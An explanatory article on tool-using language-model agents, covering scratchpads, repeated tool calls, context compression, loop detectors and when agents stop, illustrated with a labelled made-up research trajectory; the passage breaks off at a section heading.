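# AI agents that use tools and a scratchpad: repeated calls, independent sources and when to answer

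## How does an agent work from a scratchpad?

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions step by step, sees their results and decides when to finish. Given a question and a search engine, it writes a query, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. Coding agents work the same way, but their tools let them read files, edit them and run tests. The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a named tool with given arguments, such as a search with a query. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the record and enforces limits. Whatever a tool returns is called an observation.

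The model keeps no memory between steps, so before each one the harness gives it a scratchpad, a written record of the run so far, to work from. Agents built this way have some persistent faults. They repeat calls whose results are already in the scratchpad, count the same press release on four websites as four sources, and either answer before the evidence settles the question or keep searching long after it has. Developers have tried to prevent these faults with instructions, checks in the harness and training. Whether a fix works depends largely on what the model can read when it chooses its next step.

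### The cycle and its notation

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building toolkit, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. On the first turn, the model calls a shell tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. On the fourth, it briefly reports in plain text that the bug is fixed. Because this turn contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop.

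Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the same cycle down formally. Let $q$ be the question. The record that the model has in front of it at step $t$ is the history $h_t$. It starts as the question alone and grows by three items with every tool call:

$$h_1 = (q), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, \tau_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. The model draws the reasoning and the action together, given the history:

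$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the probability it gives to each possible next step, and $\theta$ is its weights. An action is either a tool call or a final answer. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, gets the observation $o_t$, and appends the reasoning, the call and the observation to the history, which becomes $h_{t+1}$. The trajectory is the whole sequence up to the last action.

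The weights stay fixed during a run, so an earlier call can influence a later choice only through the record, $h_t$. If the call has dropped out of the record, the model chooses as if it had never happened. The model samples each action from a distribution, so a call still in the record can change the probability of a repeat, but nothing in the formula rules one out.

Developers often call the whole cycle the "agent loop", which is unfortunate because "loop" also refers to a fault in the cycle. In this second sense, the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation, so $a_t = a_s$ and $o_t = o_s$ for some earlier step $s$. The history gets longer, but the agent learns nothing more about the question.

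An agent's history can get long. Liu and Zhu ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the agent, the median run made 14 to 33 searches and finished with 52,000 to 86,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's input. The number of calls can exceed the number of turns, because an agent can make several calls in one turn. The agent built on GLM 5.1 sent nearly two queries per search turn on average, while gpt-oss-120b sent one at a time.

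### From written sums to tool calls

The first scratchpads did not involve tools. Language models of the time were bad at long addition and at predicting what a program would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to the way people posed the task, because the model had to produce the result in one go, with a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem was. So they trained models to write the intermediate steps into a buffer first. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6, carry 1, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then writes 86.

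On polynomials, a model that saw four worked examples went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% with a scratchpad, and a smaller model trained on the task went from 31.8% to 50.7%. In the addition experiments, the models trained on sums of up to eight digits. The larger ones could then solve some nine- and ten-digit sums with a scratchpad, but none without one. But with only 374 human-written Python tasks to train on, the model with a scratchpad predicted 5% of outputs correctly, compared with 10% for the model without one.

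Nye and colleagues argue that writing things out should work partly because the model can store an intermediate state as text and look back at it later. This reason also applies to agents. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that a scratchpad makes states persist but does not constrain or validate the move from one state to the next. For example, a line recording that a search has already happened does not prevent the agent from repeating it.

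*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added tool use to the scratchpad, and most later agents extend its method. It treats writing text as another kind of action. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ordinary actions and $\mathcal{L}$ the space of language, the agent chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. An action from $\mathcal{L}$ is called a "thought". It has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences the next choice. For question answering with Wikipedia, the ordinary actions were to search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, and finish with an answer.

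HotpotQA is a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages. The model PaLM-540B's scores on it look modest now. It got 27.4% right with thoughts and actions together, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% with chain of thought, which is written reasoning without tools. On FEVER, which tests claim checking, thoughts and actions together did better than either alone. The best results on both came from combining tools with the model's own knowledge.

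Yao and colleagues also examined 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors. This category includes a pattern they describe as frequent and specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its previous thoughts and actions and cannot break out of the loop.

Frameworks then turned the method into a template. In the older agent software from LangChain, an open-source toolkit, the prompt contains a slot named "agent_scratchpad". Before each model call, the software fills the slot with the past actions and their observations. The agent stops after 15 iterations by default, and according to a comment in the code, removing the cap could lead to an infinite loop. Another setting, off by default, shows the model only the last few steps and hides any earlier calls.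 LangGraph, the successor, keeps the scratchpad as a list of messages, according to LangChain's migration guide. The cycle has hardly changed. According to LangChain's current documentation, *Agents*, an agent still runs until the model gives a final output or the agent reaches an iteration limit.

### Three things called a scratchpad

People now use the word for at least three different texts, and the differences matter once a run gets long.

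The automatic log is a list of tool calls and observations that the harness writes, and the model can't choose what it includes. The model writes the reasoning text before each action, and this text is closest to what Nye and colleagues meant by a scratchpad. It sits in the same record as the log but is much less reliable, since the model can write down a wrong inference as easily as a right one. The agent writes the notes file by calling a tool, and the harness stores it outside the model's context. The file contains only what the agent chose to save.

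All of this takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Some recent models can read a million tokens, but Anthropic's documentation says that its coding agent compresses the record at that size just as it does with smaller windows. Isabella He (2026) describes two ways to compress the record in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models. Clearing replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves everything else unchanged. By default, it starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Compaction starts at 150,000 tokens by default and is much more drastic. A model summarizes the whole transcript, including calls, results, reasoning and earlier summaries, and the agent continues from that summary.

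| Part of the record | After clearing | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the log | Still there | Only what the summary mentions |
| Observations in the log | Recent ones stay, older ones become placeholders | Only what the summary mentions |
| Reasoning text | Still there | Only what the summary mentions |
| Notes file | Intact, outside the window | Intact, but the agent has to open it again |

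After the harness clears a search result, the agent can see that it ran the search but not what it found. Isabella He advises having the agent call the tool again if it needs the data. This is sensible engineering, but it conflicts with a rule against identical calls. A repeated call may be wasteful or may be the only way to recover a result the harness discarded, and the call looks the same in both cases. After compaction, the agent may not even be able to see that it ran the search.

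Other harnesses differ in what they remove from the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that compresses its context in stages. When the window is 80% full, it replaces older observations with pointers to saved files. At 85% it deletes some of them. At 99% a model summarizes the middle of the conversation, and the harness saves the full history to a file and puts the file's location in the summary. The agent can recover anything in that history, but only if it opens the file. Anthropic's coding agent instead re-reads up to five files right after compaction, favoring the most recently modified, and gives only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens.

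The rules are also text in the record. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and recommends putting lasting ones in a file that the harness inserts into every request. Bui reports that even without compaction, in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, the model stopped following instructions at the top of the record, though they were still present. A developer who puts "do not repeat a search" in the first message therefore can't assume that the model will still follow that rule at step 40.

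### How a run ends

Only some endings produce an answer.

- The agent calls a finishing action. ReAct has one that takes the answer as its argument, and OpenDev has a completion tool with which the agent also reports success or failure.
- The agent replies without a tool call. Anthropic's toolkit and LangGraph both treat such a reply as the final output, so a remark like "next I will check the tests", with no call attached, would end the run as well. OpenDev first looks for unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and prompts it to go on, at most twice, before accepting the reply.
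- The run reaches a cap on steps, time or money.
- The record outgrows the context window.
- Something breaks, such as a tool or the connection to the model, or the model refuses the request.

Limits on how long an agent can run vary widely. Yao and colleagues allowed 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on FEVER because more steps did not help. Only about 1% of the runs that reached a correct answer had used all the allowed steps. Liu and Zhu allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit unless the developer does. Software also differs in how it counts steps. LangGraph counts the model's step and the tool's step separately, so three iterations in the older LangChain software correspond to a limit of seven in LangGraph.

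Designers choose what the user gets when an agent reaches its step cap. Anthropic's toolkit returns an error code and no answer. The older LangChain software by default returns a fixed sentence saying that the agent stopped. Its second mode adds an instruction to the scratchpad to answer from the previous steps, then calls the model one last time. Yao and colleagues instead fell back on a majority vote among answers that the model had reasoned out without tools. The last two methods always give the user an answer, but they do so because the steps ran out, whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

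In Liu and Zhu's experiments, the share of runs without a final answer ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 38.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Nearly all of Tongyi DeepResearch's unanswered runs were overflows, in which the agent ran out of room before answering. In many of them, it had already retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question.

### An illustration

The following prompt and trajectory are made up. The prompt contains the kind of rules developers commonly write:

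> Find out how many people the Marlow Bay shipyard employs today. You can search the web and open pages. Do not repeat an identical call. Use several independent sources. Answer only when you have enough evidence.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with the headcount. | Search "Marlow Bay shipyard employees" | Five results, including a local newspaper and a trade magazine |
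| 2 | Read the newspaper. | Open the newspaper article | 1,200 people, according to a company press release from two years ago |
| 3 | Find a second source. | Open the magazine article | 1,200 again, in the same words, credited to the same press release |
| 4 | Two independent sources agree. Check for recent changes. | Search "Marlow Bay shipyard job cuts" | A headline from last month about job cuts at the yard, with no number |
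| 5 | Confirm the headcount. | Search "Marlow Bay shipyard employees" | The same five results as in step 1 |
| 6 | The figure holds. | Answer: 1,200 | |

Step 5 breaks the first rule. The record is still complete, so the agent has no reason to run the search again. The repeat uses a step, adds the price of another search and takes up space. In Liu and Zhu's set-up, each search returns five results of up to 512 tokens each, so one duplicate can add about 2,500 tokens, which the model then rereads at every later step. Under the seven-step limit that Yao and colleagues used, the repeat would also take up a seventh of the run.

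The agent breaks the second rule at step 4, in a sentence of reasoning, without making a call. Both articles have the same evidence root, which is the original act of reporting, measuring or recording that a source's support for a claim comes from. Here it is the company's own announcement. The agent therefore has one source's worth of support but proceeds as if it had two, and if the company rounded up, both articles are wrong. The mistake also persists, because "Two independent sources agree" is now in the scratchpad, which the model reads at steps 5 and 6.

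Step 6 is a premature answer, one given before the evidence is enough to settle the question. It saves a call or two but may well be wrong, because the user asked about today, the figure is two years old, and the agent has seen a headline that casts doubt on it. The user sees only "1,200" and doesn't learn about the job cuts. At step 5, the agent could have opened that article instead of repeating the search, without making any extra calls.

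## Why do agents repeat calls that their scratchpad already records?

The shipyard run is made up, but real agents often repeat calls in the same way. In a long run, the harness may have compressed the scratchpad, so the model can no longer read the earlier call or its result. In other cases, the model repeats the call even though the whole record is still there.

*ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) described this repetition, and *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a transcript of it. The task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop in a simulated house. GPT-4 searched the cabinets, sinks and toilet, then found the soap on the countertop. The agent built on gpt-3.5-turbo opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and asked to examine cabinet 2. The environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed, so the agent opened cabinet 1 again. It opened that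 cabinet five times in all and found the same cloth each time, while writing in its reasoning that it should look elsewhere.

AgentBench tested 27 models in eight environments, and most unfinished tasks ended because the agent reached the turn limit. This happened in 67.9% of runs on knowledge-graph questions and 82.5% of runs on lateral-thinking puzzles. These figures don't measure how often agents repeated themselves, because Liu and colleagues put those agents in the same category as agents that were just slow.

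### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, make the idea of a loop precise enough for software to detect. They give each step $t$ a signature made of its tool call $a_t$ and its observation $o_t$:

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

The function $\kappa$ puts the call in a standard form, so extra spaces and argument order don't matter. A step counts as a loop if any earlier step had the same signature, and one such step is enough to count the whole run as looping. The two calls can be far apart, but their observations must match byte for byte.

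In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server starting from row 3, column 0, and got back the server at that position. It then repeated the search twice, and both of these loops returned the same server because the agent had not yet marked it as visited.

The observation belongs in the definition because many repeated calls are useful:

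| Repeated call | What comes back | Loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a build has finished | "Finished", where the last check returned "running" | No |
| Ask for the next page of results | The next ten results | No |
| Fetch a web page again after a timeout | The page, where the last call returned an error | No |
| Run a search again | The same results | Yes |
| Check the build again | "Running", as before | Yes, though the check may have been sensible |

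The definition can wrongly count a useful step as a loop, as in the last row, where an agent polls a slow job and learns that it is still running. It can also miss real loops. If a tool prints the current time with each result, no two observations match, so the detector finds no loops.

Still, defining a loop by the call alone would be much worse. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked with its full history, 6.6% of its actions were loops and 8.9% were repeated calls that returned something new, so a rule against all repeated calls would have flagged more useful steps than wasted ones. The loop definition also leaves out near-identical calls, such as reworded searches, which were more common in successful runs.

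*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same observed state, which includes details such as its location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. The state excludes the history and the step number, because both change even when the agent is repeating itself. Software can apply this test before the action runs, whereas Chen and colleagues' test has to wait for the observation. But counting repeats this way requires an environment with a visible state, and a web search has no obvious equivalent of a location or an inventory.

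### How common loops are

Most of Chen and colleagues' measurements come from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling small, specialized tools. The agents had 300 tasks and up to 30 turns for each. In the table's compressed runs, the harness summarized the record whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, or 1,400 for the Gemini models. The failure rates all come from these runs.

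| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed | Failures among looping runs | Failures among other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
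| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

These agents looped in between a fifth and almost half of their runs, even with everything in view. Size made little difference among the Qwen models. Rates were very different on other tasks. Qwen3-8B looped in 22.4% of runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the research questions that Liu and Zhu used, but in 96.5% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. ScienceWorld has its own repeat detector, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest current models, which may well loop less often.

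Across the six models with failure data, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without a loop. For Qwen3-8B under compression, looping runs contained 6.5 repeats on average, and took 10.5 more actions and used about 11,000 more tokens than runs without a loop.

### Do loops cause failures?

The gap in failure rates doesn't settle whether loops cause failure, because much of the association probably comes from the difficulty of the task. Hard tasks take more steps, and each extra step is another chance to repeat a call. With the full history, loops made up 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps but 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Repeated calls that returned a new result were also associated with failure, even though new information is unlikely to have ruined the run. The odds of failure were 2.0 times as high in runs that contained such a call and 1.6 times as high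 in runs that contained a loop.

A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent succeeds more often. Removing most of them barely raised Qwen3-8B's success rate. When the harness blocked repeated calls, the share of runs with loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7%, and success went from 25.1% to 25.3%. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own loops, the loop rate fell to 6.1% and success rose only to 25.9%. Training it on examples from other kinds of tasks raised success to 31.3% in a single evaluation, although the loop rate hardly changed, at 55.3%.

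On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent also answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of runs on those tasks, using 2.7 steps. The untrained agent had the same success rate but used 13.0 steps. The extra steps wasted money but don't seem to have made it less successful.

The training did raise the success rate of the larger Qwen models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for the 14B model and from 37.7% to 44.8% for the 32B model. This gain is hard to attribute to reduced looping alone, because the training also changed other behavior. For example, at points where the 8B model had tended to loop, the trained version finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

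Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that loops can cause failure. Their agent used Jev, a fast model that ranks a list of allowed actions without writing any reasoning. In one control experiment, whenever Jev proposed an action it had already taken twice in the same state, software substituted Jev's highest-ranked action that was still under that limit. Nothing else about the model changed. The success rate rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on household tasks, from 39% to 62% on a navigation game and from 54% to 66% on a cooking game.

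The two sets of results probably differ because of what happened after the software blocked a repeat. Jev's software replaced it with another action. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the harness returned the old result with a warning and left the model to choose another action, and the model kept proposing calls it had already made. Jev's loops could also be very long. In one run it examined, opened and closed the same microwave until it reached the 100-action limit without finishing, so breaking the loop freed most of the run for other work. Loops therefore cause failures when the agent has a better action available but runs out of steps before taking it, while an agent that can't solve the task will fail even without loops.

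### When the record is missing

Compression nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate, from 29.0% to 57.3%. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the same model summarized everything in between. Starting compression at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192 raised the loop rate from 51.0% to 64.7%. These thresholds are far below the 100,000 tokens or more at which Anthropic's tools start compressing by default, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in commercial products.

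Compression mainly increased exact loops, which rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions, while repeated calls with new results rose only from 8.9% to 10.7%. This pattern is consistent with agents redoing work they could no longer see.

The effect of compression varies a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B looped just as often with the full history as with compression. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold increase, but this compares all its full-history runs with only those runs long enough for compression to start, and long runs contain more loops anyway. On the same 139 tasks, its loop rate nearly doubled, from 33.1% with the full history to 61.9% with compression. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate rose from 40.8% to 47.1% in the same comparison.

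To isolate the effect of the record, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's compressed runs and prepared two versions of the scratchpad for each. One contained the agent's most recent completed call and its observation, and the other left them out. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when it could read the record and in 48.8% when it couldn't.

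A follow-up experiment used 150 points at which the agent had looped, where repeats are already more likely. The agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a single line stating the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. The exact wording of the record therefore matters little, as long as it includes the result.

Another experiment shows which part of the record helps. It compares points where the agent had looped with points where retrying was reasonable because the same call had previously returned a different result.

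| What the scratchpad contains | Repeats at looping points | Repeats where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The history up to just after the call ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
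| The full history up to the decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full history without the call and its result | 53.3% | 64.8% |

A note that the agent had planned the call had no effect on repeats. Adding the result cut repeats sharply, but it also discouraged sensible retries. Only the full history led the agent to distinguish sensible retries from needless ones. It still made the call about half the time when a retry was reasonable, and about a sixth of the time when it was not. The record also becomes less effective with time. The agent repeated a call in 4.9% of samples immediately after making it, but in 16.5% at the point where it had originally looped.

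When a model always picks its most likely next word, deleting failed calls from the scratchpad can cause even more repetition than keeping them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With an ordinary scratchpad, 31% of the agent's failed actions were exact copies of an earlier failed action. When the harness deleted each failed call before the next attempt, the share rose to 80%. Deletion restored the exact text that had led to the failed call, and the model produces the same call when given the same text. Random sampling would weaken this effect by adding variation.

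Summarizing part of an agent's record changes its choices less than deleting that part, but more than keeping it word for word. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured this effect on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps and can look up almost anything again. They compared the actions an agent would choose with its full history and with several shortened versions, scoring identical choices as 0. The difference was 0.149 when the latest stretch of the run stayed word for word, 0.233 when a summary replaced it and 0.289 when it was missing. By this measure, the summary preserved about two fifths of the latest stretch's influence on the agent's choices.

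Min and colleagues then restored the same app state at 590 points where compression had occurred, and let an agent running MiniMax-M3 continue for up to five actions, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action produced 0.108 more errors on average. Repeated calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action, but the increase was larger at the second and persisted. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent first makes errors because it no longer has some facts in usable form, and then looks them up again. Their count includes every repeated call, whatever it returns, so some repeats may be the only way to recover what the summary left out.

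The agents also had trouble recognizing when they were done. At the tightest limit, 2,048 tokens, agents given a summary ended the task at the right moment in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents given the full history. Dropping the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones word for word worked better than either, at 77.2%.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, also on AppWorld, and found that most compressions added a little extra work, while a small number caused nearly all the severe harm. A developer who checks only a few summaries could easily miss the harmful ones.

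### When the record is there

Missing records can't explain the 29.0% of full-history runs that looped, since the agent could read every earlier call. With compression, 57.3% of runs looped. In 25.2% of compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, and in another 32.1% it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized. Compression thus added loops over summarized calls to the kind that already occurred with full history.

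Giving the agent a clear list of what it had tried did not consistently reduce looping in tests by Chen and colleagues. The loop rate was 57.3% with an ordinary summary, 52.0% with a summary that included a trace of every executed call, 54.0% with one that included warnings about past actions, and 62.7% with one that included a ledger of tried actions. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an explicit trace had the highest loop rate of the five compression methods they tried, 64.4%.

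This is surprising, because a one-line record worked so well in the experiments on single steps. The instructions for the ordinary summary already asked the model to keep executed actions and their results, so the experiment compared several kinds of record and had no condition without one. This may partly explain the result.

Small risks also add up over a run. Suppose an agent has a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each step, the rate that Chen and colleagues found with the record present. A full-history run takes about 12 steps, and the first can't be a repeat. If the other 11 were independent, the share of runs with at least one loop would be

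$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{11} \approx 31\%$$

That is close to the real rate of 29.0%, though partly by luck, since the real steps are not independent and the risk grows as the run goes on. But the calculation shows how an agent can use its record correctly almost every time and still loop in nearly a third of its runs.

### Why a record can encourage copying

Language models have a general tendency to repeat text that is in front of them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured it by comparing probabilities such as these:

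$$P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{oranges} \mid \text{I love oranges. I love})$$

Xu and colleagues found that when a sentence had already appeared once in the text, more than 90% of its tokens became more likely. Each further repetition raised the probability again, until it leveled off. The effect, which they call self-reinforcement, was strongest for sentences that were likely to begin with, as a model's own output usually is. In their account, the model takes a shortcut by finding the same opening words earlier in the text and copying what followed.

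A scratchpad is full of the model's own output, so the same repetition could happen with tool calls. However, Xu and colleagues studied a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and nothing in its text indicated that repeating a sentence was a mistake. An agent does get such information, for instance in an error message.

Gumaan tested whether an error message in the scratchpad is enough to stop a model from copying the failed call. Gumaan added a failing call and its error message to the scratchpads of six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

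To find out why, Gumaan also showed the models the same call with a neutral reply that gave no hint of success or failure. This splits the change in log-probability into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

The copying part, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, is the effect of having the call in the scratchpad with the neutral reply. The other part, $\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$, is the effect of replacing that reply with the error message. Copying accounted for 83% of the total. In the tool-calling tasks, the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair, it made a repeat slightly less likely, but the effect of copying was much larger. Each further failure of the same call raised the probability more, as self-reinforcement predicts.

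Recording a failed call made a repeat more likely in one experiment, and deleting the record did so in another. The experiments differ in who chose the call. In the probability measurements, Gumaan supplied a failing call that the models would almost never have written themselves, so including it in the record made them more likely to write it. In the test with deleted records, the agent had chosen the failed call itself, and without the record the model made the same choice again.

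The text of a record thus makes the call easier to copy, but the result in it gives the model a reason to do something else. In Chen and colleagues' single-step experiments with Qwen3-8B, the effect of the result was clearly stronger. Copying was stronger in Gumaan's much smaller models, though within each model family the larger model copied less. Gumaan's trend line would reach zero somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, depending on which models are included, but Gumaan warns against relying on that estimate.

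*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar difference between model sizes in a game where the model repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown payoffs. The more often an option appeared in its context, the more Gemma2 2B favored it, even if it paid badly. Gemma2 27B did not have this bias, though it settled too quickly on the best option it had tried. But Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of Qwen3-8B, looped almost as often with the full history, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation for loops in larger models.

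### Training and the gap between knowing and acting

Training can also make an agent's behavior more repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small agents on simple games and a shopping task using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. In some of the games, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The agents reasoned about a problem in varied ways early in training but later produced the same fixed phrases whatever the situation. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the "Echo Trap". The variation in rewards between runs often shrank well before performance fell. In one game, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

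This kind of repetition develops over many runs, and Wang and colleagues did not count repeated calls within a run. An agent with only one way of reasoning about a situation seems more likely to choose the same action when the situation comes up again, but their experiments don't test that.

Finally, a model may have the right information and not act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that navigated simple text-based grid worlds. They asked the agents about the state of the world and tried to read the same information from the models' internal activity. Both methods often recovered facts that the agents' actions did not reflect. The gpt-3.5-turbo agent had a similar problem when it wrote that it should search elsewhere and then opened cabinet 1 again. If loops in newer agents arise in the same way, a more complete record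 won't prevent them, because the model already has the information. However, Okcu and colleagues did not study repeated tool calls, and their measurements do not identify what causes each failure.

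## What stops an agent from repeating itself?

An agent can repeat a call while the earlier result is still in its scratchpad, so keeping a better record solves only part of the problem. Developers have also told agents not to repeat themselves, used software to catch repeats, and trained models on their own loops. Some of these remedies prevent most of the repetition, but far fewer help the agent complete more tasks.

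### Written instructions

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. OpenDev, the open-source terminal agent, has a helper agent that explores code with read-only access to files. According to Bui, early versions of this helper read the same files over and over. Its prompt now includes instructions to stop when the evidence is clear or progress stalls, along with the warning that "re-reading the same file triggers immediate stop". Bui reports that the new prompt resolved the problem but gives no counts. Because the prompt introduced several instructions at once, it is unclear how much the line about re-reading contributed, if at all.

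There is little controlled evidence that such a line works on its own. Neither Bui nor Chen and colleagues compared the same agent with and without one. The closest test used the compressed record with warnings about past actions, which hardly reduced looping. Instructions at the top of a long record also lose influence, so OpenDev adds a software check that can halt the run even if the model ignores them.

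### How a loop detector works

A detector runs in the harness and needs no judgment from the model. It usually works in four steps:

1. Put the call in a standard form, so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments don't matter.
2. Turn the tool's name and arguments into a fingerprint. OpenDev uses MD5, a function that maps text of any length to a short code, so comparing two calls only requires comparing two codes.
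3. Compare the fingerprint with those of recent calls. OpenDev keeps the last 20.
4. Respond if the same fingerprint has appeared too often. OpenDev's limit is three.

The first time an agent reaches that limit, OpenDev skips its tool calls for that turn and adds a warning to the record, suggesting a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. If the user agrees, OpenDev allows the call once and then reactivates the detector. If the user refuses, OpenDev sends the agent another message and the run continues.

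Bui added this check after watching agents try repeatedly to read a file that did not exist. OpenDev already had a cap on steps and a counter for consecutive reads, but both took effect late and treated reading ten files the same as reading one file ten times. Bui does not report how often the new check fires or what difference it makes.

Detectors vary in what they compare. OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, has a rule that flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same observation four or more times in a row. Chen and colleagues describe this rule as similar to their own.

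| Detector | What has to match | Where it looks | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDev | The call | The last 20 calls | Third use |
| OpenHands | The call and its result | Consecutive steps | Fourth use |
| Chen and colleagues | The call and its result | The whole run | Second use |
| Yu and colleagues | The action and the observed state | Earlier steps in the run | Third use |

In the made-up shipyard run, the agent repeated its first search at step 5. Chen and colleagues would count that as a loop, while OpenDev and OpenHands would let it through because it was only the second use. Allowing a second use makes sense for a tool that interrupts people's work, since a lower limit catches more waste but also stops more calls made for a good reason.

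OpenDev compares only the calls, so it can act before the repeated call runs. But it would also stop an agent that checks three times whether a build has finished.

### What exact matching misses

An agent that keeps alternating between two files, reading A, B, A, B, never makes the same call twice in a row, so the OpenHands rule alone would never detect the loop. OpenDev's window would detect it at the fifth call, when A appears for the third time. But if an agent cycles through ten different calls, no stretch of 20 contains the same call three times, so the window would miss the cycle, which could run until something else ended it.

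Exact matching misses reworded queries. If an agent searches for "Marlow Bay shipyard employees" and then for "Marlow Bay shipyard staff", the two calls have different fingerprints, even if both return the same five pages. A looser rule would catch this but would also flag a lot of ordinary work. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B made near-duplicate calls in 46.7% of its actions, and runs containing them failed less often than others. Switching back and forth between two sets of arguments made up only 0.4% of actions, but the odds of failure were 3.1 times as high in runs where it occurred.

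*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, software designed to detect these wider patterns while a coding agent works. One of its detectors replaces each call with a label for its purpose, such as a search, an edit or a failed test, and fires when a sequence of labels occurs three times in a row. Another describes each step with numbers, including the length of the reasoning, the tool used, the length of the result and the time taken, and fires when three neighboring stretches of the run look alike.

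A separate language model then judged that 29 of the 48 alarms about cycles and 1,134 of the 1,841 about similar stretches were justified, so nearly four in ten were mistaken or unclear. Such mistakes aren't surprising in debugging, where a programmer who edits and tests five times in a row may be making steady progress. By contrast, ToolPulse's rule, which requires three identical calls in a row, fired in only 34 of 1,080 runs. The three models in those runs were all larger than Qwen3-8B, and the rule is stricter than Chen and colleagues' rule.

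### Adding a warning to the record

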